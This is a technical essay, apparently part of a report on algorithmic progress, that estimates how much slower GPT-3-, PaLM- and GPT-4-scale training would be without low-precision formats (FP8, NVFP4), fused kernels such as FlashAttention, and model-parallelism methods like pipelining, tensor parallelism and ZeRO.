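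JAX, a numerical library from Google, lets programmers choose the level of precision. Its documentation describes the BF16 setting as the fastest and least precise, and the FP32 setting as similar to full precision.

With six passes, matrix multiplication takes six times as long. If it takes up 60–80% of a BF16 training step, and 32-bit storage at most doubles the rest, the whole step takes about 4 to 5 times as long. The main case uses this factor for PaLM's TPU v4. But with the TPU's default setting, FP32 code would still multiply in BF16. Only storing and moving 32-bit values would slow the step, making it at most 1.2 to 1.4 times as long on the same assumptions. The lower bound uses this smaller range.

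### Training in 8 and 4 bits

The chips used to train GPT-3, PaLM and (reportedly) GPT-4 had no FP8 circuits, so formats below 16 bits don't affect those models' costs. For models trained today, these formats make going back to FP32 more expensive.

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, could multiply numbers in FP8, and Nvidia supplied software for doing so. But *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that no open-source large model was trained with FP8 before DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

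*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek limited the loss of accuracy from training in FP8. Most matrix multiplications ran in FP8, but attention, normalization, the input and output layers, and the component that assigns tokens to experts stayed in higher precision. DeepSeek also gave each small group of values, either a strip of 128 or a block of 128 by 128, its own scaling factor, so that an extreme value could distort only the values in its own group. Because the tensor cores add up FP8 products with only about 14 bits of precision, the program moved the partial sums to FP32 after every 128 terms.

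The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares this method with BF16 on two smaller models and finds that the training loss stays within 0.25% of BF16's. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money, since DeepSeek had to write its own routines. The H100's peak FP8 speed therefore seems to have been of little use to developers of open models for two years. FP8 has since become useful for saving memory as well as for speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that it saves about 16 GB of activation memory per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3.

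Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, can also multiply 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit format has only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, adds a scaling factor for every 16 values and another for the whole matrix. Nvidia's training method rounds gradients randomly, so that 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages to 2.25. It also mixes groups of values to spread out extreme ones before rounding, and keeps the most sensitive layers in higher precision.

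Training in 4-bit formats went from a test to full-scale use in under a year. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and nearly matched FP8 training, with slightly worse results on coding. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (March 2026) still described 4-bit formats as unproven on larger mixture-of-experts models, but Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) reported using NVFP4 for an entire pretraining run. In one test, switching to 8 bits near the end lowered the loss but did not improve the model's scores on other tasks.

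*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) followed in June and described a model with 550 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. To compare 4-bit training with BF16, Nvidia switched to BF16 for 74 billion tokens at three points in the run, rather than training a second copy. The 4-bit loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. The run became unstable at one stage, but so did the BF16 branch, so the number format was probably not the cause.

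Some layers still need more than 4 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in NVFP4, and training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, training remained stable to a trillion tokens, and the final loss was less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training. The ranking of the methods they compared did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens, so relying on short tests can lead to choosing the wrong one.

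The speed gain from 4-bit training is again well below the ratio of peak speeds. On Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, the 4-bit peak is four times the BF16 peak. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured an 8-billion-parameter model on Blackwell GPUs at 18,800 tokens per second per GPU in BF16. Nvidia's NVFP4 software reached 27,600 (1.5 times as fast), and Hu's fastest program reached 37,900 (2.0 times as fast).

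Lower quality offsets part of that gain. One of Hu's faster versions, at 37,200 tokens per second, ended with a loss 2.1% above BF16's. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute, so making up 2.1% would take about 50% more compute. That would reduce a twofold speedup to about 1.3-fold. A gap of 0.4%, like that of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, would take only about 8% more compute to close. This correction is rough, and may be too large because scores on other tasks don't always follow the loss.

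## Training without fused attention and other fused kernels

With tensor cores, a training step spends a larger share of its time on simpler operations limited by memory speed. Engineers cut this time with fused kernels. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and a fused kernel performs several operations without writing the intermediate results to main memory. FlashAttention, the best-known example, has made training about three times as fast for some models, but it would speed up training for a model of GPT-3's shape by only a few percent.

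### When memory limits the speed

A GPU stores data in a large main memory and copies it to small, fast on-chip memory to work on it. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) puts the bandwidth of an A100's main memory at 1.5–2.0 terabytes per second and that of its on-chip memory at about 19 terabytes per second. But the on-chip memory holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the chip's 108 processors.

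An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second and move 1.5 terabytes per second to or from main memory, or about 200 operations per byte. Memory limits the speed of any step that does fewer operations per byte than this, and arithmetic limits the rest. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations and moves three matrices of n² numbers, or 6n² bytes in a 16-bit format, so it does n/3 operations per byte. When n is 12,288, the width of GPT-3, that is about 4,100, so arithmetic is the limit. Adding two lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes, so the arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all the time.

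Fusion helps with steps limited by memory bandwidth. Three simple operations in a row on the same list take three reads and three writes if each has its own kernel, but one read and one write if a single kernel does all three. Dao and colleagues point out that the saving is smaller in training, because the kernel still has to store activations in main memory for the backward pass.

### How FlashAttention works

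Attention starts from three matrices, Q, K and V, each with one row per token. A standard program works in three steps:

1. It multiplies Q by the transpose of K, which gives a score for every pair of tokens, and writes the scores to main memory.
2. It reads the scores back, applies softmax, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and writes the weights to main memory.
3. It reads the weights back and multiplies them by V, so that each token's output is a weighted average of the rows of V.

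Each layer of GPT-3 computes attention in 96 parallel units called heads. In each head, the query matrix Q has 2,048 × 128 numbers, or about 262,000, while the matrix of scores has 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million. The standard program moves a matrix of that size to or from GPU memory four times in the forward pass alone.

FlashAttention never stores the full matrix of scores. It loads a block of each input onto the chip, computes a small tile of scores, uses the tile to update the output and discards it. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight is the exponential of a score divided by the sum of the exponentials in the whole row, and the kernel has computed only part of the row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from overflowing, but a later tile may contain a larger score than any computed so far.

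The kernel therefore keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row and corrects them as it goes. Suppose a row's scores, 1, 3, 2 and 5, arrive in two tiles of two. After the first tile, the maximum is 3 and the sum is e^(1−3) + e^(3−3) = 1.135. The second tile raises the maximum to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(3−5), which gives 0.154, and adds e^(2−5) + e^(5−5) = 1.050. The total, about 1.203, is the same as if the kernel had summed all four scores at once. The kernel multiplies the partial output by the same factor, so the result is exact apart from rounding.

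FlashAttention keeps the output and the softmax statistics for each row instead of the attention weights, which it recomputes tile by tile during the backward pass. This adds a seventh matrix multiplication to the six that attention otherwise needs in a training step. Unlike most recomputation, it saves time as well as memory, because computing a tile on the chip is faster than reading it from main memory.

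Dao and colleagues measured the effect of fusing attention in GPT-2 medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, on an A100. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the time for the forward and backward passes together fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Moving 40.3 gigabytes takes about 27 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, while the arithmetic would take less than 3 milliseconds at the tensor cores' full speed.

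### Reported speedups

How much FlashAttention speeds up a whole training run depends heavily on the code it replaces. On eight A100s, GPT-2 small and medium trained 3 to 3.5 times as fast with FlashAttention as with the widely used Hugging Face code, but only about 1.7 times as fast as with Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which already had some fused kernels.

For BERT-large, a text-understanding model from Google, the reported gain is 15%. Training took 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 minutes for Nvidia's record-setting program, and both times vary by about a minute and a half between runs. The comparison is a poor measure of the value of fusing attention, because nearly all the record attempts on Nvidia GPUs already used an earlier fused attention kernel, Apex FMHA.

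Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, gives a cleaner comparison by training models of GPT-3's design, but much smaller, with and without the kernels. The speeds are in TFLOP/s per A100:

| Parameters | Context (tokens) | No FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 | Speedup with version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 8,192 | 72 | 170 | 220 | 3.1 |
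| 2.7 billion | 2,048 | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 8,192 | 80 | 175 | 225 | 2.8 |

The best result, 225 TFLOP/s, corresponds to an MFU of 72%. Dao counts attention scores for every pair of tokens, but a language model needs only about half of them because each token attends only to earlier ones. Counting half would lower the result to about 186 TFLOP/s, or 60% of the peak. The speedups would stay the same because every column uses the same count.

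### Later versions

Version 1 reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak speed in the attention step. It assigned each head of each sequence to one processor, which left some processors idle when the batch contained only a few long sequences. Version 2 also divides each sequence among processors, and it does fewer operations outside matrix multiplication. Each of those operations takes an A100 up to 16 times as long as an operation on the tensor cores. These changes roughly doubled the speed, to as much as 73% of the peak.

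The same program reached 335 TFLOP/s on an H100, only about a third of that chip's peak. FlashAttention-3 (2024) made better use of the H100 by overlapping different kinds of work. As *Sim-FA* (2026) describes, some groups of threads fetch data while others compute, and while the tensor cores multiply one tile, other circuits compute the softmax of another. FlashAttention-3 also supports FP8, but it does not run on Nvidia's next data-center chip, the B200.

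On the B200, exponentials have become a bottleneck. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate in *FlashAttention-4* that in the forward pass, a tile of 128 by 128 scores needs 1,024 clock cycles for matrix multiplication and 1,024 for exponentials. The H100 computes exponentials at the same rate per cycle but takes twice as many cycles for the multiplication, which leaves more time to compute the exponentials while the multiplication runs. FlashAttention-4 therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic circuits. It also skips the correction for a new maximum unless the maximum has risen enough to matter.

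Version 4 reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's 16-bit peak. Its forward pass was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as that of version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. Nvidia has since adopted many of the same techniques, and newer cuDNN releases perform about as well. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) reported a further gain of 7.3% on average. *FLAMIA* (November 2026) presented attention kernels that train in 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

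### Why the gain depends on the model's shape

Dao adds a term for attention to the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so that a sequence of s tokens takes

6 × s × parameters + 12 × layers × d × s²

where d is the model's width. A standard Transformer has about 12d² parameters per layer, so the first term is 72 × layers × s × d². Dividing the second term by the first gives s/(6d), the arithmetic of attention relative to that of all the other matrix multiplications. It is 22% for GPT-2 small, with a context of 1,024 and a width of 768, but under 3% for GPT-3, which is 16 times as wide and has only twice the context.

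Unfused attention takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic because it moves so much data. The 40.3 gigabytes measured for GPT-2 medium equal about 19 passes over its attention matrices. If other models need the same number of passes, GPT-2 small moves about 0.5 gigabytes per layer for each sequence, and GPT-3 moves about 15. For GPT-2 small, moving this data takes 0.32 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second, and the matrix multiplications take 0.43 milliseconds at 125 TFLOP/s, which is 40% of an A100's peak. For GPT-3, the same steps take 10 and 183 milliseconds.

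Amdahl's law converts these shares into a gain for the whole run. If a step takes a fraction p of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. However large k is, the gain cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). The next table takes k as 9.2, the factor by which FlashAttention reduced GPT-2 medium's memory traffic.

| Model and context | s/(6d) | Share of time spent moving attention data | Estimated speedup from fusing attention |
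|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 1,024 | 22% | 43% | 1.6 |
| GPT-3, 2,048 | 3% | 5% | 1.05 |
| GPT-3's width, 8,192 | 11% | 17% | 1.2 |
| GPT-3's width, 100,000 | 136% | 54% | 1.9 |

The estimate for GPT-2 small is close to the measured speedup of 1.7 times over Megatron-LM, but the method underestimates the speedup at longer contexts. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it predicts 1.25 times at 2,048 tokens and 1.7 times at 8,192, while Dao measured 1.4 and 3.1. One reason is that FlashAttention skips most of the attention scores that a language model doesn't need, while a standard program computes them and then discards them. The estimates in the last two rows are therefore probably too low.

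For GPT-3 itself, 5% is too high. The V100's memory is slower than the A100's, but the run did its multiplications at only 24.6 TFLOP/s, so moving attention data would have taken about 2% of the time. GPT-3 also used partial attention in half of its layers, which lowers the share further.

### Long contexts

At 100,000 tokens, the larger problem is running out of memory. One head's scores need 20 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and those of all 96 heads in one GPT-3 layer need 1.9 terabytes. An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes. In Dao and colleagues' tests with masking on a 40-gigabyte A100, PyTorch's standard attention completed the forward and backward passes at 4,096 tokens but ran out of memory at 8,192. FlashAttention reached 65,536 tokens on the same chip because its memory use grows in proportion to the context length rather than its square.

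A team without a fused kernel could still have trained on long contexts by using ordinary operations to compute the attention scores a block at a time, a method Rabe and Staats published in 2021. According to Dao and colleagues, this method uses much less memory than standard attention but runs at about the same speed or slightly slower, so most of the memory traffic would remain. The team could limit that traffic by training mainly on short texts and extending the context near the end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on progress in training methods, describes a technique called YaRN that reduces the compute needed for this kind of extension.

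### What GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 would have lost

GPT-3 and PaLM predate FlashAttention, so removing it adds nothing to their cost. OpenAI and Google also could not have used Apex FMHA for these models, because it ran only on A100s and handled sequences of at most 512 tokens.

OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used FlashAttention for GPT-4. Its engineers knew the technique by July 2023, after GPT-4's release, when Dao credited two of the ideas in FlashAttention-2 to a kernel by Phil Tillet in OpenAI's Triton project. GPT-4's width is also undisclosed, but if it resembled GPT-3's, fused attention would have been worth about 5% at a context of 2,048 tokens and 20% or somewhat more at 8,192.

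Simpler fused kernels already existed when OpenAI and Google trained GPT-3 and PaLM. Megatron-LM combined masking with softmax, and XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning programs, fuses many simple operations automatically. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reports that cutting data movement made a BERT layer train 1.30 times as fast and the whole model 1.19 times as fast. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports that fusion raised the speed of a model of GPT-3's size by 19%, from 113 to 135 TFLOP/s per GPU, and that of a model with 530 billion parameters by 11%.

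The 19% speedup is for A100s, and the gain on GPT-3's V100s would have been smaller. On the A100s, the fused kernels raised throughput from 113 to 135 TFLOP/s, which saved 1.4 milliseconds per trillion operations. If all of that time was spent on memory traffic, the same traffic would take roughly twice as long on a V100, or about 3 milliseconds. GPT-3's run took about 41 milliseconds per trillion operations, so it would have been only 6–8% slower without these kernels, if OpenAI had them at all.

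The proportional loss is even smaller for a team that also goes back to FP32. FP32 doubles memory traffic but makes the whole run take about three times as long, so unfused kernels would add only about 5% to GPT-3's cost. On an A100, where FP32 slows training by a factor of 8 to 12, unfused attention at GPT-3's width and 8,192 tokens would add about 4–5% instead of 20%. Multiplying the separate slowdown factors for number formats and fusion would therefore overstate the total slowdown.

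For PaLM, the main case needs no extra factor, because Google had released an experimental version of XLA with TensorFlow 1.0 in early 2017, and a team porting old software to a TPU would need such a compiler anyway. The lower bound keeps the simpler fused kernels for all three models, since a good team could write them within a year.

### The value of one more kernel

Engineers are still improving kernels, increasingly with the help of AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini models. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Alexander Novikov, a researcher at the company, confirmed in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the 1% applies to the whole training process.

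By Amdahl's law, this kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A 1% saving would be worth $5 million a year to a company that spends $500 million a year on final training runs, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2024. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%, which would cut training time by about 2.5% if attention took up a tenth of it.

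Other recent gains also look large because they are for single kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a system at Meta that writes kernels automatically, reports speedups of 1.2 to 2 times in most configurations of one fused kernel. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) reports a gain of 85% for one fused operation. *MegaScale* (2024) measured a whole run with a 175-billion-parameter model that already had Megatron-LM's kernels, and found that more efficient operations added 1.7 percentage points of MFU, or about 3% more speed. FlashAttention-4 already reaches 71% of the B200's peak, so it could become at most 1.4 times as fast without a lower-precision format or a different method.

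## Training without model parallelism

Model parallelism, which splits one model over several chips, determines whether a training run is possible at all, whereas low-precision arithmetic and fused kernels make it cheaper. GPT-3 does not fit on a V100, so without model parallelism or a substitute for it, a team could not have trained it at any price. A slowdown factor can therefore be calculated only for a particular substitute. A 2017 team could have placed layers on different GPUs by hand, or kept the weights in its servers' main memory. The cost of placing layers by hand depends mostly on how many GPUs the team wants to use at once.

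### How much memory GPT-3 needs

Throughout training, the chips must hold the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's values. With Adam, these take 16 bytes per parameter in both FP32 and mixed precision, so GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take 2.8 terabytes. Holding that much requires 88 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, before counting activations. PaLM's 540 billion parameters take 8.6 terabytes at the same rate.

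With data parallelism alone, 32 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter limits a model to 2 billion parameters. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) puts the practical limit at 1.4 billion for PyTorch's standard data parallelism. It is lower because activations and temporary buffers also take up memory, and some of the free memory is in fragments too small to use. In extreme cases, the paper's runs failed with over 30% of the memory still free. GPT-3 has about 125 times as many parameters as this practical limit.

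Activations would have been a smaller obstacle. Korthikanti and colleagues estimate that a Transformer layer stores

s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h) bytes

in 16-bit training, where s is the context length, b the number of sequences the chip processes at once, h the model's width and a the number of attention heads. For one GPT-3 sequence this comes to 2.9 gigabytes per layer and 275 gigabytes for all 96 layers. But recomputation was already available. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, showed that a network of n layers can train with memory proportional to the square root of n. With 100 layers, for instance, a program can save every tenth layer's output and recompute ten layers at a time, so it holds about 20 layers' worth of data instead of 100. Their method cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image model from 48 gigabytes to 7.

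Saving only the input of each GPT-3 layer takes 4.8 gigabytes per sequence in 16 bits, plus enough memory to recompute one layer. By January 2018, *SuperNeurons* (2018) had described software that automatically decided, for each segment of a network, whether to keep recomputed values or compute them again. Recomputation does not shrink the training state, which was the main problem.

### One layer per GPU

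Each of GPT-3's 96 layers has about 1.8 billion parameters, so its training state takes 29 gigabytes and just fits on a 32-gigabyte V100. A 2017 team could have put one layer on each of 96 GPUs. But each layer needs the output of the one before it, and *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) points out that only one stage of such a chain is active at a time. Each GPU would work 1/96 of the time, so the run would use 96 times as many chip-hours as one with no idle time.

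Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, cut each batch into pieces, called micro-batches. As soon as the first GPU finishes one piece, it passes the result on and starts the next. Suppose there are p GPUs in the chain and m pieces. The last piece enters the chain after m − 1 time slots and takes p more to get through it, which makes m + p − 1 slots, and each GPU is busy for m of them. The idle share is therefore

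(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

The backward pass runs along the chain in the other direction and leaves the GPUs idle for the same share of the time. With 96 GPUs, that share is 99% if the batch is not split and 20% if it is split into 384 pieces. Splitting the batch therefore lowers the slowdown factor from 96 to 1.25.

Huang and colleagues found the idle time almost negligible once there were four times as many pieces as chips, as there are with 384 pieces and 96 chips. The formula's 20% is probably a little pessimistic, because a chip can do some of its recomputation while it would otherwise be waiting. But when they split a 48-layer Transformer over eight TPUs, cutting the batch into 32 pieces made training only 4.8 times as fast, whereas the formula predicts 6.6. The comparison is not exact, because they adjusted batch sizes to fit the memory. The method also worked well on P100s without fast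 links between them, since each GPU sends only the activations at its boundary.

I expect a 2017 team training GPT-3 would have thought of pipelining within weeks or months rather than years. Two pipelining systems, PipeDream and GPipe, came out about a year and about 17 months after the cutoff, but those dates probably overstate the delay for a team that had to train GPT-3. Google's 2016 translation system already overlapped the work of successive layers, and the team would have seen that 95 of its 96 GPUs were idle. It would also have had to split each batch, because the activations of all 1,536 sequences take 4.4 terabytes for one layer alone. It would therefore already have been sending sequences through the chain of GPUs one by one, and would only have had to start the second before the first came back.

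A factor of 96 therefore reflects a badly run job, and a usable estimate of the benefit of model parallelism has to let the team cut the batch. Making the result fit in memory would have taken more work. In FP32, the activations of a single layer need more than the 3 gigabytes left on each GPU. The team could have moved Adam's running averages to the server's main memory, which would have freed 14.5 gigabytes and slowed training only slightly, because the program uses them only once per batch. Each GPU also has to keep every piece's input, about 100 megabytes per sequence, until that piece's backward pass. GPipe runs all the forward passes first, so each GPU would have to hold 384 inputs, which take 39 gigabytes. Later programs alternate forward and backward passes, so each GPU holds at most 96 inputs at once, which take 9.7 gigabytes.

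### Why the price depends on the number of GPUs

Pipelining is cheap only while there are enough pieces to go round. GPT-3's batch had about 1,536 sequences according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, and the smallest piece is one sequence. To use more than 96 GPUs, the team would train several copies of the chain with data parallelism, and each copy would get fewer pieces. The next table assumes that a busy GPU reaches 8.2 TFLOP/s in FP32, a third of the speed that OpenAI measured:

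| Copies of the model | GPUs | Pieces per copy | Idle share | Slowdown factor | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without overlap | 96 | 1 at a time | 99% | 96 | 1,200 years |
| 4 | 384 | 384 | 20% | 1.25 | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 1,536 | 96 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 years |
| 96 | 9,216 | 16 | 86% | 6.9 | 11 months |

The last row is close to the roughly 10,000 GPUs that OpenAI used. A team could have had a small slowdown factor or a tolerable training time, but not both. A larger batch would supply more pieces, but beyond a certain size the model needs more tokens to learn as much. A 2021 method called TeraPipe splits the sequences themselves, which works for GPT models because each token attends only to earlier ones. A clever team might have thought of this too, though nobody seems to have published it for Transformers in their first years.

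PaLM would have been harder to place on chips by hand. Each of its 118 layers has about 73 gigabytes of training state, and a TPU v4 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the team would have had to divide every layer among at least three chips.

### Keeping the weights in main memory

A team could have avoided splitting the model by storing it in the servers' main memory and copying each layer to the GPU when it was needed. Researchers had published the basic idea by 2016, in a program called vDNN. A GPU has to read GPT-3's 700 gigabytes of FP32 weights twice per training step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. A V100's connection to main memory carries at most about 16 gigabytes per second in each direction, so this takes about 88 seconds. The arithmetic for a single sequence takes about 260 seconds at 8.2 TFLOP/s. Good software could therefore copy most of the weights during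 the arithmetic, while sending the gradients back to main memory.

Real servers would be slower than this calculation suggests. Several GPUs often share one connection, and 2.8 terabytes is more than the main memory of a typical GPU server, so some of the data would have to come from other servers over a slower network. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite a finding that such transfers can take up to half of training time, which would mean a factor of 2. The pipeline has the same factor on 1,536 GPUs, so a lower bound of 1.25 to 2 for GPT-3 looks reasonable if the team accepts a run of more than a year.

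The transfers add relatively little time here because FP32 arithmetic is so slow. At GPT-3's real speed, a sequence takes only 87 seconds, and reading 16-bit weights twice takes 44 seconds. The penalty for copying weights is therefore proportionally larger with mixed precision. Multiplying that penalty by the FP32 factor would overstate the total, as it would with unfused kernels.

### Splitting the layers themselves

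Tensor parallelism, a form of model parallelism that divides individual matrices among chips, removes most of the conflict between cost and speed. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) worked out a simple version for Transformers in *Megatron-LM*. Part of each layer consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. In GPT-3, the first matrix has 49,152 columns and the second has 49,152 rows. With eight GPUs, each holds 6,144 columns and the matching 6,144 rows. It multiplies the input by its columns, applies the function, and multiplies the result by its rows, all without communicating with the other GPUs. Adding the eight outputs gives the result of the full computation.

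Cutting the first matrix by rows would work less well because each GPU would have only part of every sum. The function is nonlinear, so the GPUs would have to combine their results before applying it. Attention is easier to divide, because each GPU can take 12 of the 96 heads.

Tensor parallelism needs four all-reduces per layer in each training step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. An all-reduce adds up corresponding numbers from all the GPUs and gives every GPU the totals. For one GPT-3 sequence in 16 bits, this is about 350 megabytes of traffic per GPU per layer, or 2.8 gigabytes for eight layers. A pipeline sends only 50 megabytes from one stage to the next in each pass. Tensor parallelism therefore suits GPUs in the same server, which have fast links, and pipelines suit the slower network between servers.

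Suppose a team divides each of GPT-3's layers among eight GPUs and puts eight layers on each group. The chain then has 12 stages instead of 96. On 9,216 GPUs, with 16 pieces per copy, the idle share falls from 86% to 41% and the slowdown factor from 6.9 to 1.7. Interleaving, introduced in 2021, reduces the slowdown further by giving each group several separate sets of layers, such as 1–2, 25–26, 49–50 and 73–74. Each piece then passes through the GPUs four times in shorter steps. This divides the idle time by four and lowers the factor to about 1.2, but it also quadruples the traffic between stages. Pipelining alone cannot achieve this because the model's depth limits the number of chips, as *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) notes. OpenAI split GPT-3 both within and between layers during training, according to Brown and colleagues.

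Shoeybi and colleagues implemented tensor parallelism with only a few extra lines of PyTorch and no new compiler. A 2017 team could plausibly have done the same, especially since Dean and colleagues had split layers across many machines by 2012. However, this simple way of dividing a Transformer came two years after the first Transformer, even though several groups were looking for one. If the lower bound included tensor parallelism, the factor for GPT-3 would be close to 1 even on thousands of GPUs.

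Layout affects training speed even when all the parallelism methods are available. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* compared combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism for a 162-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s. Training was fastest when each tensor-parallel group filled one eight-GPU server, and a poor combination could halve the speed.

### Dividing the training state

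ZeRO keeps data parallelism but stops storing the same values on every chip. It has three stages:

| What the chips divide | GPT-3's training state per chip, on 1,024 chips | Communication compared with ordinary data parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,800 GB | 1 |
| Optimizer values | 702 GB | 1 |
| Optimizer values and gradients | 352 GB | 1 |
| Optimizer values, gradients and weights | 2.7 GB | 1.5 |

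Only the last stage would let GPT-3 train without model parallelism, because the 16-bit weights alone take 350 gigabytes, too much for a single chip to hold. In this stage, each chip stores a small part of every layer and collects the rest of a layer from the other chips just before using it, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass.

This makes it possible to measure what model parallelism is worth to a team that has a good substitute. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* ran a model of GPT-3's size both ways on A100s, with a batch of 1,536 sequences:

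| A100s | Sequences per GPU with ZeRO | TFLOP/s per GPU, ZeRO alone | TFLOP/s per GPU, tensor and pipeline parallelism | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 4 | 144 | 153 | 1.06 |
| 768 | 2 | 88 | 149 | 1.7 |
| 1,536 | 1 | 44 | 141 | 3.2 |

With ZeRO alone, the run would take 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 GPUs, compared with 43 and 23 days for the combined method. Adding GPUs doesn't shorten the run because each one has to collect all the weights, however few sequences it processes. ZeRO works quite differently from the pipeline but has the same weakness as a substitute, so model parallelism again becomes more valuable as the number of chips grows. These figures don't apply directly to 2017, because ZeRO dates from 2019.

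Rajbhandari and colleagues reported a much larger advantage in the other direction. On 400 V100s, their program, ZeRO, trained models with 80 to 100 billion parameters up to ten times as fast as Megatron-LM. A 40-billion-parameter model under Megatron-LM, spread over two servers, reached only about 5 TFLOP/s per GPU, less than 5% of the peak. But ZeRO also used tensor parallelism within each 16-GPU server, and divided only the optimizer values and gradients. For the largest models, the Megatron-LM runs spread each tensor group over eight or more servers and used total batches of 12 sequences or fewer, compared with several hundred for ZeRO. The tenfold gap shows how poorly tensor parallelism performs across slow links, and a team with pipelines would avoid using it that way.

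### Storing fewer activations

When a model is split into a chain of p stages, the first stage needs as much memory for activations as the whole model would need for one piece of the batch. It has only 1/p of the layers, but it must hold activations for p pieces at once to keep the chain busy. Tensor parallelism divides most of the activations among GPUs, but each GPU still keeps a full copy of the rest.

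Korthikanti and colleagues dealt with both problems. Sequence parallelism divides the remaining activations by token. It adds no traffic when combined with tensor parallelism, because an all-reduce already consists of two steps, one that leaves each GPU with part of the totals and one that shares the parts, and the program does some of its work between them. Selective recomputation discards only the attention scores and related values, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic to recompute. In GPT-3 these make up 70% of the activations, and recomputing them adds 2.7% to the FLOP.

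By the formulas in "Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models", eight-way tensor parallelism alone leaves 56 gigabytes of activations on each GPU in the first pipeline stage for a model of GPT-3's size. Adding sequence parallelism lowers this to 34 gigabytes, and adding selective recomputation as well lowers it to 10. An 80-gigabyte A100 then has room for both the activations and the training state, so whole layers don't have to be recomputed.

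The run is possible without this technique, so removing it only slows training. For a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, the technique raised MFU from 42.1% to 54.2%, so removing it would make the run cost 1.29 times as much. In the 2021 Megatron-LM tests, full recomputation lowered throughput by up to a third on small batches, but it also freed memory for larger batches, which reduce pipeline idle time. At those larger batch sizes, training was up to twice as fast as the best run without recomputation.

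### Measured results

The main results with these methods are:

| Work | Parameters | Chips | Ways of dividing the model or its training state | TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoeybi and colleagues, 2019 | 8.3 billion | 512 V100s | Tensor | 29 | 23% |
| Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2019 | 100 billion | 400 V100s | Tensor, ZeRO | 38 | 30% |
| *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021 | 1 trillion | 3,072 A100s | Tensor, pipeline | 163 | 52% |
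| Korthikanti and colleagues, 2022 | 530 billion | 2,240 A100s | Tensor, pipeline, sequence | 169 | 54% |

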